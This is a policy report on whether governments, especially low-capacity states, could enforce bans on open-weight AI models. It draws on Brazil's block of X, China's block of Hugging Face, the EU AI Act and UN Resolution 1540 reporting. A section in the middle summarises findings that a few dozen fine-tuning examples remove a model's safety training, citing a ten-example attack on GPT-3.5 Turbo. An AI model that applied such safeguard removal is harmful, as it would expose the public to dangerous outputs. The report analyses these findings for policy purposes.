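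Axios' *X calls return to Brazil amid ban "inadvertent"* (2024) reports the providers' association's explanation that providers could not just block X's new addresses, because these changed constantly and also served banks and large internet platforms. According to Congresso em Foco's *Drible de Elon Musk ao bloqueio judicial deixa provedores de mãos atadas*, the federal government and many city halls also used Cloudflare, so a broad block would have affected their websites too.

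X called its return inadvertent, and Cloudflare's chief executive called the timing a coincidence. Anatel, the regulator, accused X of deliberately defying the court and needed Cloudflare's help to restore the block. Techdirt's *ExTwitter's Brazil Ban Evasion* reports that Cloudflare agreed to separate X's traffic from that of its other customers, so providers could block X without harming anyone else. Moraes also threatened X with a fine of 5 million reais a day (Almeida, *Top court justice orders X to end new blockade circumvention*, 2024). By Thursday 19 September the site was offline again (Inquirer, *X goes offline again in Brazil*, 2024).

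Brazil's block kept most people off X, but many stayed. The best measure of its effect covers only political posts. FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma* counted an average of 616,000 a day in the month before the block and 140,000 a day in its first week, a fall of 77%. About 82,000 profiles a day were still posting on politics, though some may have belonged to Brazilians abroad. Lincoln Daily News' *Musk's X skirts Brazil ban and returns to some users* reported a separate count of posts from Brazil on all subjects, which found 939,000 on 17 September, while the block was in force, and more than two million by late afternoon on the day X returned.

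Some users moved elsewhere. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025), a study of the rival network Bluesky, lists the ban among the events that seem to have driven its growth. ABC News' *X requests it be reinstated in Brazil after complying with judge's orders* reports that X then complied with Moraes's orders and asked to return. He lifted the suspension on 8 October, and some providers took until the next day to restore access, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024).

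### A file needed only once

Brazil's block succeeded because X wanted its Brazilian users back, and because a social network is not much use to people once most of their friends have left. Neither reason applies to a model file, which a user has to download only once.

A 4-gigabyte model takes 320 seconds to download over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Kimi K3, compressed to 1.4 terabytes, is 350 times as large and would take about 31 hours.

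| Model file | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 35 gigabytes (70 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 47 minutes | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1.4 terabytes (Kimi K3 at 4 bits) | 31 hours | 3 hours | 19 minutes |

These are minimum times, since hubs and networks often deliver less than the full speed of a line. The 31-hour download on a home connection gives a government enough time to act if it does so on the day of release. However, an organization with enough chips to run Kimi K3 probably has a much faster line and could finish downloading before an official had drafted a blocking order.

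The reopening on 18 September would have mattered far more if Brazil had been blocking a model hub instead of X. Restoring the block a day later ended most people's use of X, but users would have kept any files they had downloaded from a hub. In 24 hours, a connection of 100 megabits a second can carry about 1.08 terabytes, which is three-quarters of Kimi K3 or 270 copies of the 4-gigabyte model.

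A block that stops most attempts is also less useful against a file than against a social network, because one successful download can be copied. Suppose each person who tries to download a model has a 77% chance of failing, matching the percentage fall in political posts on X. If ten people try independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.77^10, or about 7%. With 20 people, it is about 0.5%. The comparison is rough, because a fall in posts is not a failure rate and determined people succeed more often than casual ones. The block therefore looks even weaker against determined people, who are the ones a regime would worry about.

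A few weeks' delay might still help if a dangerous model gave attackers a new way into common software, because defenders could use the time to fix the software. But the blocking state would gain little unless the attackers were inside its borders.

### China's block on Hugging Face

China has much stronger tools because its government filters traffic that crosses the border, so it does not depend on thousands of companies each making their own changes. A user reported trouble reaching Hugging Face on 8 May 2023, and access then returned for a while. A ChinaTalk contributor who signs as L-Squared, relying mainly on posts by Chinese developers, wrote in *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that the site had been unreachable without a VPN since at least 12 September. Hugging Face confirmed the problem in October, and a spokesperson told Matsakis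 (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, that the company could do little about government regulations.

The Chinese government gave no reason for blocking Hugging Face. L-Squared thinks a likely reason is that the hub offered models that did not comply with China's new rules on generative AI, which had come into force in August. A secondary aim may have been to move developers to Chinese platforms. Neither aim requires keeping the weights of any particular model out of the country. Researchers at companies and universities often had legal access to VPNs, so they could keep using the hub.

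Chinese developers could also get models elsewhere. ModelScope, a hub that Alibaba launched in November 2022, had more than 1,000 models and 45 million downloads by the end of July 2023. Some software makes it easy to switch sources. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a documentation page for the programming library MindNLP, lists ModelScope and a mirror of Hugging Face among the library's download sources.

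The substitutes were poor at first. A search for Meta's Llama models on Gitee, a Chinese code repository, found about 200 results, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Baidu's hub required developers to use Baidu's own software, and companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site. One engineer in Beijing wrote to China's cybersecurity emergency center that training models had become almost impossible. He also called several government departments, each of which sent him to another. L-Squared expected individual programmers and beginners to suffer most, because many lacked a reliable VPN and one programmer had recently lost three years' salary for using one.

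Some developers predicted that the block would leave China behind in AI. Its leading companies have not fallen behind, and they now publish some of the most capable open models in the world. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, even though most people in China cannot access the site. The block may still have hurt small developers considerably, and we could not tell from the success of Moonshot or Alibaba.

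China has treated GitHub, the American site where programmers store and share code, more gently. It has blocked GitHub at times but always restored access, and Interconnect's *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI* says this is because losing the site would damage the country's technology industry. If even China, with its own repositories and millions of programmers, finds a lasting block on GitHub too damaging, a smaller country should think hard before blocking a hub its developers depend on.

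### What a block would cost a developing country

No developing country besides China appears to have openly blocked a model hub. A student in Pakistan complained in the Hugging Face forum thread *Hugging Face Website Access Issue in Pakistan* that the site worked only through a VPN, but the error message came from the hub's own limit on requests. Turkey has restricted the chatbot Grok, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes this as the first case of its kind. But a chatbot runs on its company's servers and needs continuous access, so it is more like X than like a model file.

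The closest case is India, where the telecommunications department ordered providers in December 2014 to block 32 websites, including GitHub. The case shows that a ministry can cut off a code repository with a single order. It does not show how much work Indian programmers lost, and there is little evidence on such losses in any country.

The direct cost to a government would be low. Suppose a country has 30 internet providers and receives a weekly list of new mirrors from an international body. One official could send the list to providers and answer their questions, and another could test whether the sites were still reachable on the main networks. Two or three people with some legal help could probably do the job, though this is a guess. Brazil's difficulty in reaching 20,000 companies is unusual, and a small country with few providers would have an easier time.

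A government blocking a model hub would need a law that lets officials add mirrors to the block without going back to court for each one. Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, recommends orders that let prosecutors or police name new sites carrying substantially the same content. It also asks for the lists of sites as plain digital files, because providers cannot easily feed images into their systems. Both measures are easy to get right, and a treaty body could supply a template for the law and the file.

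If the list included a whole hub, users would bear the larger burden. A university in Ghana or Bangladesh that lost Hugging Face could turn to ModelScope, as Chinese developers did, unless the regime required blocking that too. A government that blocked only the American hub would push its developers toward Chinese models, and the prohibited file might still be on ModelScope.

### Whether a ban can reach the hubs

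Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is more hopeful about enforcement. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the United States should test open models for dangerous abilities and ban those that fail. To use a banned model, people would have to find the weights on a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies. MacCarthy sees the real gap in facilities, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction, and wants the United States to close it by cooperating with other countries, above all China.

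He is replying to a common objection, which he quotes from the reporter Tony Peng. Peng says that once a developer publishes weights, people share them around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding Americans while bad actors abroad kept downloading them.

Peng is right about speed for small models, and nearly right for large ones when the person downloading has a fast connection. But many people who wanted to run Kimi K3 would have to rent chips even after downloading it, and a ban that reached the main cloud companies would make that considerably harder. A 4-gigabyte model runs on an ordinary laptop, so people could use it without those companies.

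MacCarthy also compares his ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce although some people break them. The comparison is fair for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, which would fall if most criminals found a model too troublesome to get. The comparison is much weaker where one user could cause a catastrophe. MacCarthy himself cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer. Banning such a model would reduce the number of people who have it, but someone willing to start a pandemic would also be willing to look for an illegal copy.

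The offshore gap is large because it includes ModelScope, a Chinese hub. A Chinese developer could publish a model there that the United States had banned, and Hugging Face's compliance would then make little difference outside America. MacCarthy would make access to the US market depend on following American safety rules, which might persuade companies with American customers to comply, but China would still have to agree to remove models from its own hubs. The dispute between MacCarthy and Peng therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China cooperate, and very little on how well Ghana or Bangladesh blocks websites.

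### Removal at the hub

If the United States and China did agree, removing models at the hub would spare other states most of the work. Deleting a file from Hugging Face removes it from the site for visitors from every country, without requiring orders to internet providers or affecting lawful models. Anatel similarly advises Brazilian judges to send orders about illegal videos and posts to the platform, because only the platform can find and remove them.

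Hugging Face can already remove individual models. It took down several that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, but left up similar models of President Biden. A regime would need more consistent removals, and would have to decide how far the hub should search for modified versions under other names. A hub can at least examine the files it stores, which an internet provider cannot.

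A government that objects to a model the rest of the world accepts could ask the hub to withhold that model only from visitors in its country. GitHub does this with some repositories in China, so its Chinese users keep access to the rest of the site. This would suit a small state far better than a block, though the hub would have to agree. Brazil could pressure X by threatening its access to a large market, and Starlink by freezing its assets. Ghana has no comparable leverage over Hugging Face, which did not change its practices even for China.

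Deleting a model from a hub would limit its spread only if done very early, because a popular model would have many copies within hours. Hugging Face was already serving more than a million model downloads a day in 2023, or about 700 a minute across the whole site. The hub could avoid this problem by holding back very large or very capable models until they had been reviewed. It would then be enforcing a supplier-side control, and the duty would fall on the few countries where hubs operate.

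Other states would be left with only the occasional mirror to block. If the hubs had removed a model early, blocking a short list of mirrors by name would keep casual users away with little effort. Finding copies on domestic servers would be a separate, harder task. Some mirrors would use a shared delivery network such as Cloudflare, as X did in September 2024. A small regulator could not count on Cloudflare to separate a mirror's traffic from that of other sites at its request, so it would be better for an international body to make the request on behalf of all the regime's members.

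## Policing hosting and fine-tuning, judged by the European Union's AI Act

If the main hubs withdrew a model, copies would remain on servers in many countries, and some of their owners would have altered them. A government that wanted to police those copies would need a rule for when an altered model becomes someone else's responsibility. The European Union has such a rule under its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) have applied since August 2025. The EU has far more money and technical staff than a typical developing country, so whatever it finds difficult will probably be harder for developing countries.

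The Act still allows companies to publish weights, so it is not a release regime. Its duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the European market under its own name. A company that uploads a model to a hub remains the provider, and storing the file does not make the hub one. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the European market and another company sells a product there that contains the model, the seller becomes the provider. A developing country could copy that last rule cheaply, since its officials would often be dealing with a local seller instead of a foreign developer.

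### Who answers for an altered model

The AI Act does not specify how much someone must change a model to become its new provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set a threshold in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction because the same adjustment takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would have been harder on people who work with large models. It acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at first but expected the number to grow.

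Many developers do not publish how much computation they used in training. Someone who cannot find or estimate the figure uses a fixed substitute, which depends on whether the original model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. For models with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. For other models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model.

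If a model was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this figure can use up to 10^24 FLOP on its changes before it becomes a provider. A company that does not know the figure becomes one at the substitute threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one-thirtieth as much. A small company could therefore take on legal duties mainly because the original developer kept the training figure secret.

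A new provider is responsible only for its own changes. It must document them, set a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the altered one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

The Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. A developer that releases the weights under a free license, explains the model's design and use, and does not charge for it can skip the technical documentation and need not appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and summarize its training data. A model does not qualify if its license forbids commercial use or makes companies with many users ask permission, or if it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training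 uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice that, so their developers could not rely on the exemption in Europe even if they published the weights.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, test their models, order them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. Forkast, a trade outlet, reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 providers on 29 August and had issued no fines by early September. These first few weeks are too short a period to judge the law by.

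A recall order would work well against a closed model, which its developer can switch off, but the developer of an open model could do little more than delete its own copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that license terms do not help much either, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the license prohibited military use. The EU's voluntary code of practice therefore encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release.

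### Removing safeguards with a few dozen examples

A model gets most of its knowledge from a long initial training run. It is trained to refuse dangerous requests in a much shorter round at the end, and another short round can undo that training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The paper also cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

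A small fine-tuning job uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. If training the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, about 240,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. The draft agreement would require a report at 10^22 FLOP, about 2,400 times as much as the fine-tuning.

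Removing safeguards could take even less. Ten passes over 50 examples of 500 tokens each, for instance, would total 250,000 tokens.

| Training on a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Times below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards with 50 examples | 250,000 | 1.05 × 10^17 | 9.5 million |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset | 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 | 240,000 |
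| Reaching the draft agreement's reporting level | 24 billion | 10^22 | 100 |
| Reaching the EU threshold | 2.4 trillion | 10^24 | 1 |

At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a server with eight H100s would finish the 10-million-token job in about nine minutes and the 50-example job in 13 seconds. Real jobs run more slowly, and loading the model takes time, but both jobs would still finish long before an inspector could arrive.

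The Commission could not solve this by lowering the threshold. A limit of 10^17 FLOP would catch the person with 50 examples, but it would also catch anyone who trained the same model on about two novels' worth of text. A hospital that taught a model the hospital's abbreviations would have to register. Cheung and Wang report more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, which gives a sense of how many models a lower threshold might cover.

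The threshold is reasonable for the Act's own purposes. The Commission wanted documentation from companies that substantially change what a model can do, and it had good reason to exempt everyone else. Computation is a fair measure of how much new material someone has taught a model, but it doesn't reliably indicate danger, because the most dangerous change may teach the model almost nothing new.

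A regulator could test behavior instead, by sending the altered model a set of dangerous requests and counting how many it answers. An international body could write and update the test, so that a small ministry would only have to run it. But officials would need the model first, and they could not infer bad intent from a poor result. People who fine-tuned models for harmless purposes have weakened the safeguards by accident, according to research cited by Özcan and colleagues. A sensible rule would let such people fix the model before they faced a penalty.

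### The staff behind the rules

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is large for this field. Before the office's new powers took effect, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*.

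Not all of these people enforce the Act. The two units responsible for compliance and safety had 71 staff in total, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If each of them checked one Qwen derivative every working day and did nothing else, they would need more than six years to check 100,000.

The European Commission expects to add about 40 people in 2027. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists posts for lawyers, case managers and specialists in testing models, protecting weights, AI chips, and biological and chemical risks. The posts depend on the EU budget, and the first contract lasts one year. Even if the Commission filled them all and nobody left, the two units would have 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according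 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Recruiting may be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had trouble filling posts when it had a little over 125 people.

A smaller country could not scale these numbers down in proportion to its population, because testing a model takes about the same work whether the country has 5 million people or 450 million. The EU's smaller members avoid the problem because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27, so Malta does not need its own laboratory. A group of African or Southeast Asian states could set up a similar joint office, though they would have to agree to follow its decisions.

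EU members must enforce most of the Act's rules on AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. They had until 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force, to name the national authorities responsible. Several missed the deadline, even though naming an authority mainly takes a law or a cabinet decision. The draft agreement on data centers would give every member 120 days to find and register its chip clusters. Meeting that schedule would require low-capacity states to do more than several European governments managed in three times as long.

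### Powers on paper in twenty jurisdictions

Outside the EU, very few of the bodies that governments have created specifically for AI can penalize anyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidelines and strategies of the EU and 19 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. None of the 20 has a frontier developer, but all have some influence over how others use AI.

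The survey counts 144 public bodies with some part in governing AI. Governments created 31 of these specifically for AI, and only four of the 31 (13%) have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. The other 113 are older bodies, such as ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities, and about 65 of them (roughly 58%) can enforce rules.

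The officials who can impose penalties are generally not the ones governments hired to understand AI. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, can test a model thoroughly but cannot order its developer to change it. A financial supervisor can withdraw a bank's license but may have no staff who can tell whether the bank's chatbot has lost its safeguards. Combining this expertise and authority would be easier than building a new regulator. The government could give the testing body's findings legal weight with the existing regulator, or lend the regulator a few engineers.

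Most of the rules are advice. Of the 382 relevant provisions Schwab and colleagues found, 22% are in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules that require developers to assess their models' risks. Korea's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and Korea also requires a model to meet two other conditions. Of 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a violation. The rest most often rely on the regulated company to monitor itself.

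The African countries in the survey are closer to being low-capacity states than Japan or France, and they have less regulation in place. Kenya has a strategy and a demanding bill, but no binding rules yet. Nigeria has a bill. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and has no relevant rules. Brazil has the most binding provisions outside the EU, but they cover matters such as courts and elections, and its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years.

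Enforcement in practice may be stronger or weaker than these counts suggest. Schwab and colleagues record the powers a body has on paper, not whether it has the staff or money to use them. They also chose fairly influential countries, so poorer states probably have less capacity. But rules that look weak can work. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, industry first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on chatbots, but chatbots on commercial sites now identify themselves as AI.

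### What a small ministry could police

A low-capacity state would do best to start with organizations that it already licenses, taxes or pays.

| Target | What officials could use | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial hosts | Business licenses and a list of prohibited models | Renamed or altered copies, and hosts abroad |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks and records of large chip rentals | Short fine-tuning jobs and small models |
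| Suppliers to the government | Contract terms and tests before payment | Everything the government does not buy |
| People with private machines | Evidence seized in a criminal investigation | Nearly all use |

A commercial host advertises its services, so officials can find it. The law could require it to remove a prohibited model when it receives a notice, and to stop customers from offering the model to the public. India already has a similar rule, under which online intermediaries that fail to act on certain unlawful AI-generated material lose their legal protection against claims over what users post. Such a rule gives hosts a financial reason to act, so the ministry does not have to search every server.

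Inspecting hosting companies would be manageable. If a country had 30 of them and sent two officials to each for two days a year, the visits would take 120 working days, about half of one full-time job. The officials could check whether each company kept customer records and acted on notices, without needing to examine every model file. A small country could reasonably send files of doubtful origin to an international laboratory.

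Cloud customers are harder to police because a host that rents out chips may not know what its customers run on them, though it knows who they are, how many chips they rent and for how long. A rule could require the host to check the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a very large model and keeps them for weeks. Running Kimi K3 at 4 bits takes at least 18 H100s, so such a rule would cover a business that offered the model to many users, but not the nine-minute fine-tuning job, which would look like any other short rental on the bill.

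Public procurement may be the easiest place to begin, since a government needs no new law to set conditions for its own purchases. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires ministries to check a generative AI system before release and again after a major update to its model. A developing country could ask its suppliers to name the model they started from, describe their changes and pass a standard safety test. Suppliers would have a good reason to cooperate because they want the contract. These checks would protect the government's own services but would do little to stop criminals from using models outside government contracts.

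Governments could also use bank supervision to police AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance in 2026 that calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. The guidance is advisory, but a bank that ignored it would risk its license. In many poor countries, the central bank has better-trained staff than the technology ministry, so this approach might work there too. But a financial supervisor can act only on the companies it licenses, and its existing rules may require a report only when money or personal data goes missing.

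None of this would reach private machines. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, without an account or a connection to a cloud company. A person who downloads a small model, removes its safeguards and uses it at home leaves no company records for officials to inspect. Searching homes and laptops for model files would take more police than any country could spare and would be seriously intrusive for very little gain. A state can realistically punish only what people do with a model on their own machines, for instance when investigators find one on a fraudster's computer.

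A release regime should therefore not hold states responsible for the models on their residents' computers. Supervising hosts and public suppliers is about as much as anyone could expect of a government. If the regime judged governments by the number of illegal copies in their countries, almost every member would be in breach.

### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights may make AI harder to supervise. He expects that if governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Many countries in the Global South cannot train a capable model, so he sees open weights as one of the few ways they can build their own AI services.

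He draws on three kinds of evidence, and none of it comes from a restriction on weights.

The first is the smuggling of AI chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 at 2025 prices. The case shows that valuable goods attract smugglers, but to judge whether the export controls failed, we would also need to know how many chips they kept out. Copying a file is much easier than smuggling a chip, so evasion could well be worse for weights, though this is an inference from the comparison.

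The second is a survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is closer because it concerns people getting around a ban on AI. But the figure counts organizations where somebody may have broken the rule, not how many employees did, and the survey could not show whether use rose or fell after the ban. These employees also mostly used public services whose operators can see what users type, unlike people who run an altered model in private.

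Gomes's third kind of evidence is the growth of local use. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and people could run many of them on home computers. This growth shows that people who lost access to a commercial host could run models on their own computers instead, though restriction did not cause the growth, since the models were freely available at the time.

China's block on Hugging Face is a better test, and it partly supports Gomes. Some developers turned to VPNs, and others moved to Chinese hubs such as ModelScope. The Chinese government can supervise ModelScope more easily than an American website, so the block probably increased official oversight of the developers who moved there. This fits the qualified form of Gomes's argument, in which he accepts that governments can monitor more activity if they provide a lawful alternative, such as subsidized access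 to monitored cloud services. China already had domestic hubs, but Ghana or Bangladesh would have to pay for a substitute or persuade someone else to provide it.

The loss of oversight would also depend on how much oversight a country already had. Gomes worries that use will move out of places where someone could audit it. In a country where nobody audits the cloud companies, the regulator loses little oversight when a model moves from a rented server to a laptop. His concern about dependence seems stronger there. A local company that could no longer use an open model would have to send its customers' data to a foreign API, whose owner could raise the price or close the account.

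He also argues against restriction on the grounds that closed models have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues' cheap attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has never published, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. That is a fair objection to anyone who regards closed models as safe. But a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, test the result and cut off the customer, and nobody can do this when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own machine.

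Gomes would instead put safeguards in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. Machines already sold would lack these safeguards, which is also a problem for the hardware controls that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

His argument gives a low-capacity state good reason to keep restrictions narrow. If the state told its hosts to remove only a short list of dangerous models, most customers would have no reason to leave. A ban on all open weights would push out the lawful businesses that the state could have supervised, and the people who wanted a dangerous model would still have their copies.

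## Reporting duties and the record of Security Council Resolution 1540

A government that told its hosting companies to remove a prohibited model would also have to report this to other governments. States have reported to the UN in a similar way since 28 April 2004, when the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution obliges every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people and groups not acting under a state's lawful authority. A country with no reactor and no chemical industry has the same basic duty as France or Russia.

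The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* traces the resolution to the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad. Both events persuaded governments that treaties between states did not cover smugglers and terrorists.

### Binding laws and requested reports

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) bars states from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against them. States must also control dangerous materials at home, at the border and when companies export them. The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", which gives a small country room to pass a short statute but makes it hard to say when any country has done enough.

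The Council decided that states must have laws, but only called upon them to report on the steps they had taken or planned, and it asked for the first report within six months. In UN resolutions, "decides" normally creates a legal duty, while "calls upon" usually makes a request.

The 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's members, receives the reports. With the help of a small group of experts, it records each state's measures in a matrix, a table of several hundred fields that each stand for one element of the resolution. A state can then write a voluntary action plan listing what it still has to do. If it needs money, training or equipment, it can ask the committee to look for a donor.

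| Step | Status | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and enforce laws | Binding | 56% of matrix fields filled worldwide in the 2022 review |
| Send a first report | Requested | 185 of 193 states by October 2025 |
| Name an official contact | Voluntary | 157 states by March 2026 |
| Write an action plan | Voluntary | 39 states by October 2025 |
| Ask the committee for help | Voluntary | Five requests in the year to October 2025 |

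Surprisingly, states have done far better at what the Council asked them to do than at what it ordered. The figures for reports, plans and requests come from a statement by the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025), and the number of contacts comes from *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

First reports came in slowly. Mozambique's brought the total to 185 states by March 2022, according to a UN summary of a Council meeting, and the total was still 185 in late 2025. *Towards the Next Decade* (Bosman 2024) mentions nine states, six of them African, that first reported between the committee's 2016 and 2022 reviews. That means 176 had reported by 2016, twelve years after the resolution.

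### Filing a report and enforcing a law

As the Stimson Center explains, the 56% figure is the number of filled fields in all the matrices divided by the total number of fields. It doesn't measure enforcement. A customs law fills a field whether officers use it every week or nobody has applied it for ten years. The committee warns in *1540 Matrices* that the tables are not a tool for measuring compliance.

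Even by this generous measure, the regions differ greatly. The African Group at the UN had 38% of its fields filled in 2021, up from 30% in 2016, while the group of Western European and other states stayed at 86%. If the African Group kept gaining eight points every five years, it would reach the Western figure in about 2051. It gained only four points between the two reviews on border and export controls, which most resemble a restriction on model weights.

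UNODA reports that by March 2026, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had passed national export-control legislation. The other five may control some goods under ordinary customs law, but they still had no dedicated statute almost 22 years after the Council made export controls mandatory. At a forum in Manila that month, Japanese and Philippine officials stressed that it is no longer enough to judge a system by its licensing procedures and lists of controlled goods, because how well officials use them matters equally.

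A release regime could easily produce the same result. A ministry could truthfully report that its parliament had banned the hosting of certain models, and other governments would still not know whether anyone had contacted a hosting company. Reports would be more useful if they covered a few things that officials can count, such as how many removal notices they sent, how many hosts they visited and how long the hosts took to respond. A small office could also provide these figures more easily than it could fill in several hundred fields about legislation.

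They would not stop a government from inventing answers, but a hub or a large cloud company could check some of those answers against the notices it had received.

### Mozambique and Costa Rica

Mozambique, for example, submitted its first report about 17 years after the October 2004 deadline. In June 2022 other states elected it to the Security Council for a two-year term. A candidate has an obvious reason to improve its record before the vote, though the timing may be a coincidence. In November 2024, within three years of its first report, Mozambique co-hosted a regional course in Addis Ababa with the committee to train the officials who handle the resolution in their own countries. This is encouraging diplomatically, but it is little evidence of what happens at Mozambique's ports.

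Costa Rica's experience better illustrates the labor involved. The country began work on a national action plan in August 2025 at a workshop led by the Organization of American States. A second workshop followed in San José on 29 and 30 April 2026. According to UNODA, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions took part, the foreign ministry coordinated them, and Germany paid for the event.

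Forty people working for two days is 80 working days, not counting the first workshop, the preparation or the writing. At the end, Costa Rica had the priorities for a plan but was still turning them into measures. The workshops were eight months apart, about twice the 120 days that the draft agreement on data centers allows for registering chips. Costa Rica is richer and better administered than most low-capacity states, so a poorer country would probably take longer.

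Weapons controls involve unusually many agencies, from health laboratories to the navy, and a release regime would need fewer. Suppose six bodies each spent three days on a report: the telecommunications regulator, the technology ministry, customs, the police, the data protection authority and the central bank. If one coordinator spent another ten days, the report would take 28 working days. An annual report would take about an eighth of a full-time job, and a report every 90 days, the interval in the draft agreement, would take nearly half. These figures are guesses, but writing the reports looks manageable; it would be harder to find out what they are supposed to contain, which someone must do first.

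A single official often does this work. The Stimson Center (2022), in presenting a survey of the resolution's national contacts, describes roles that range from coordinating everything a government does on the subject to a much smaller part. When such an official retires or moves to another ministry, the reports may stop.

States find it harder to keep reporting than to report once, even when they chose to take on the duty. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons, must file an initial report, then report their arms imports and exports by 31 May each year. Nijs (2026), in *Arms Trade Treaty Status of Reporting*, counts 94 initial reports from the 116 states that owed one, or 81%. Of the 115 states that owed an annual report for 2025, only 61% had filed it by 27 August 2026. Some of the rest will presumably file late.

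A quarterly duty imposed on every country would very likely do worse than Resolution 1540. Most low-capacity states would also report no change each quarter, so it would make more sense to ask them for one full report and then a short notice whenever something changed.

### Offers of help and few requests

By October 2025, 46 states and 20 international organizations had offered assistance, yet the committee had received only five requests for it in the previous year. It posted two in July, from Benin and Guatemala, on its *What's New?* page. The UN's summary of a Council meeting in August 2025 gives a figure of 33 requests from 24 states, but it is unclear what period this covers.

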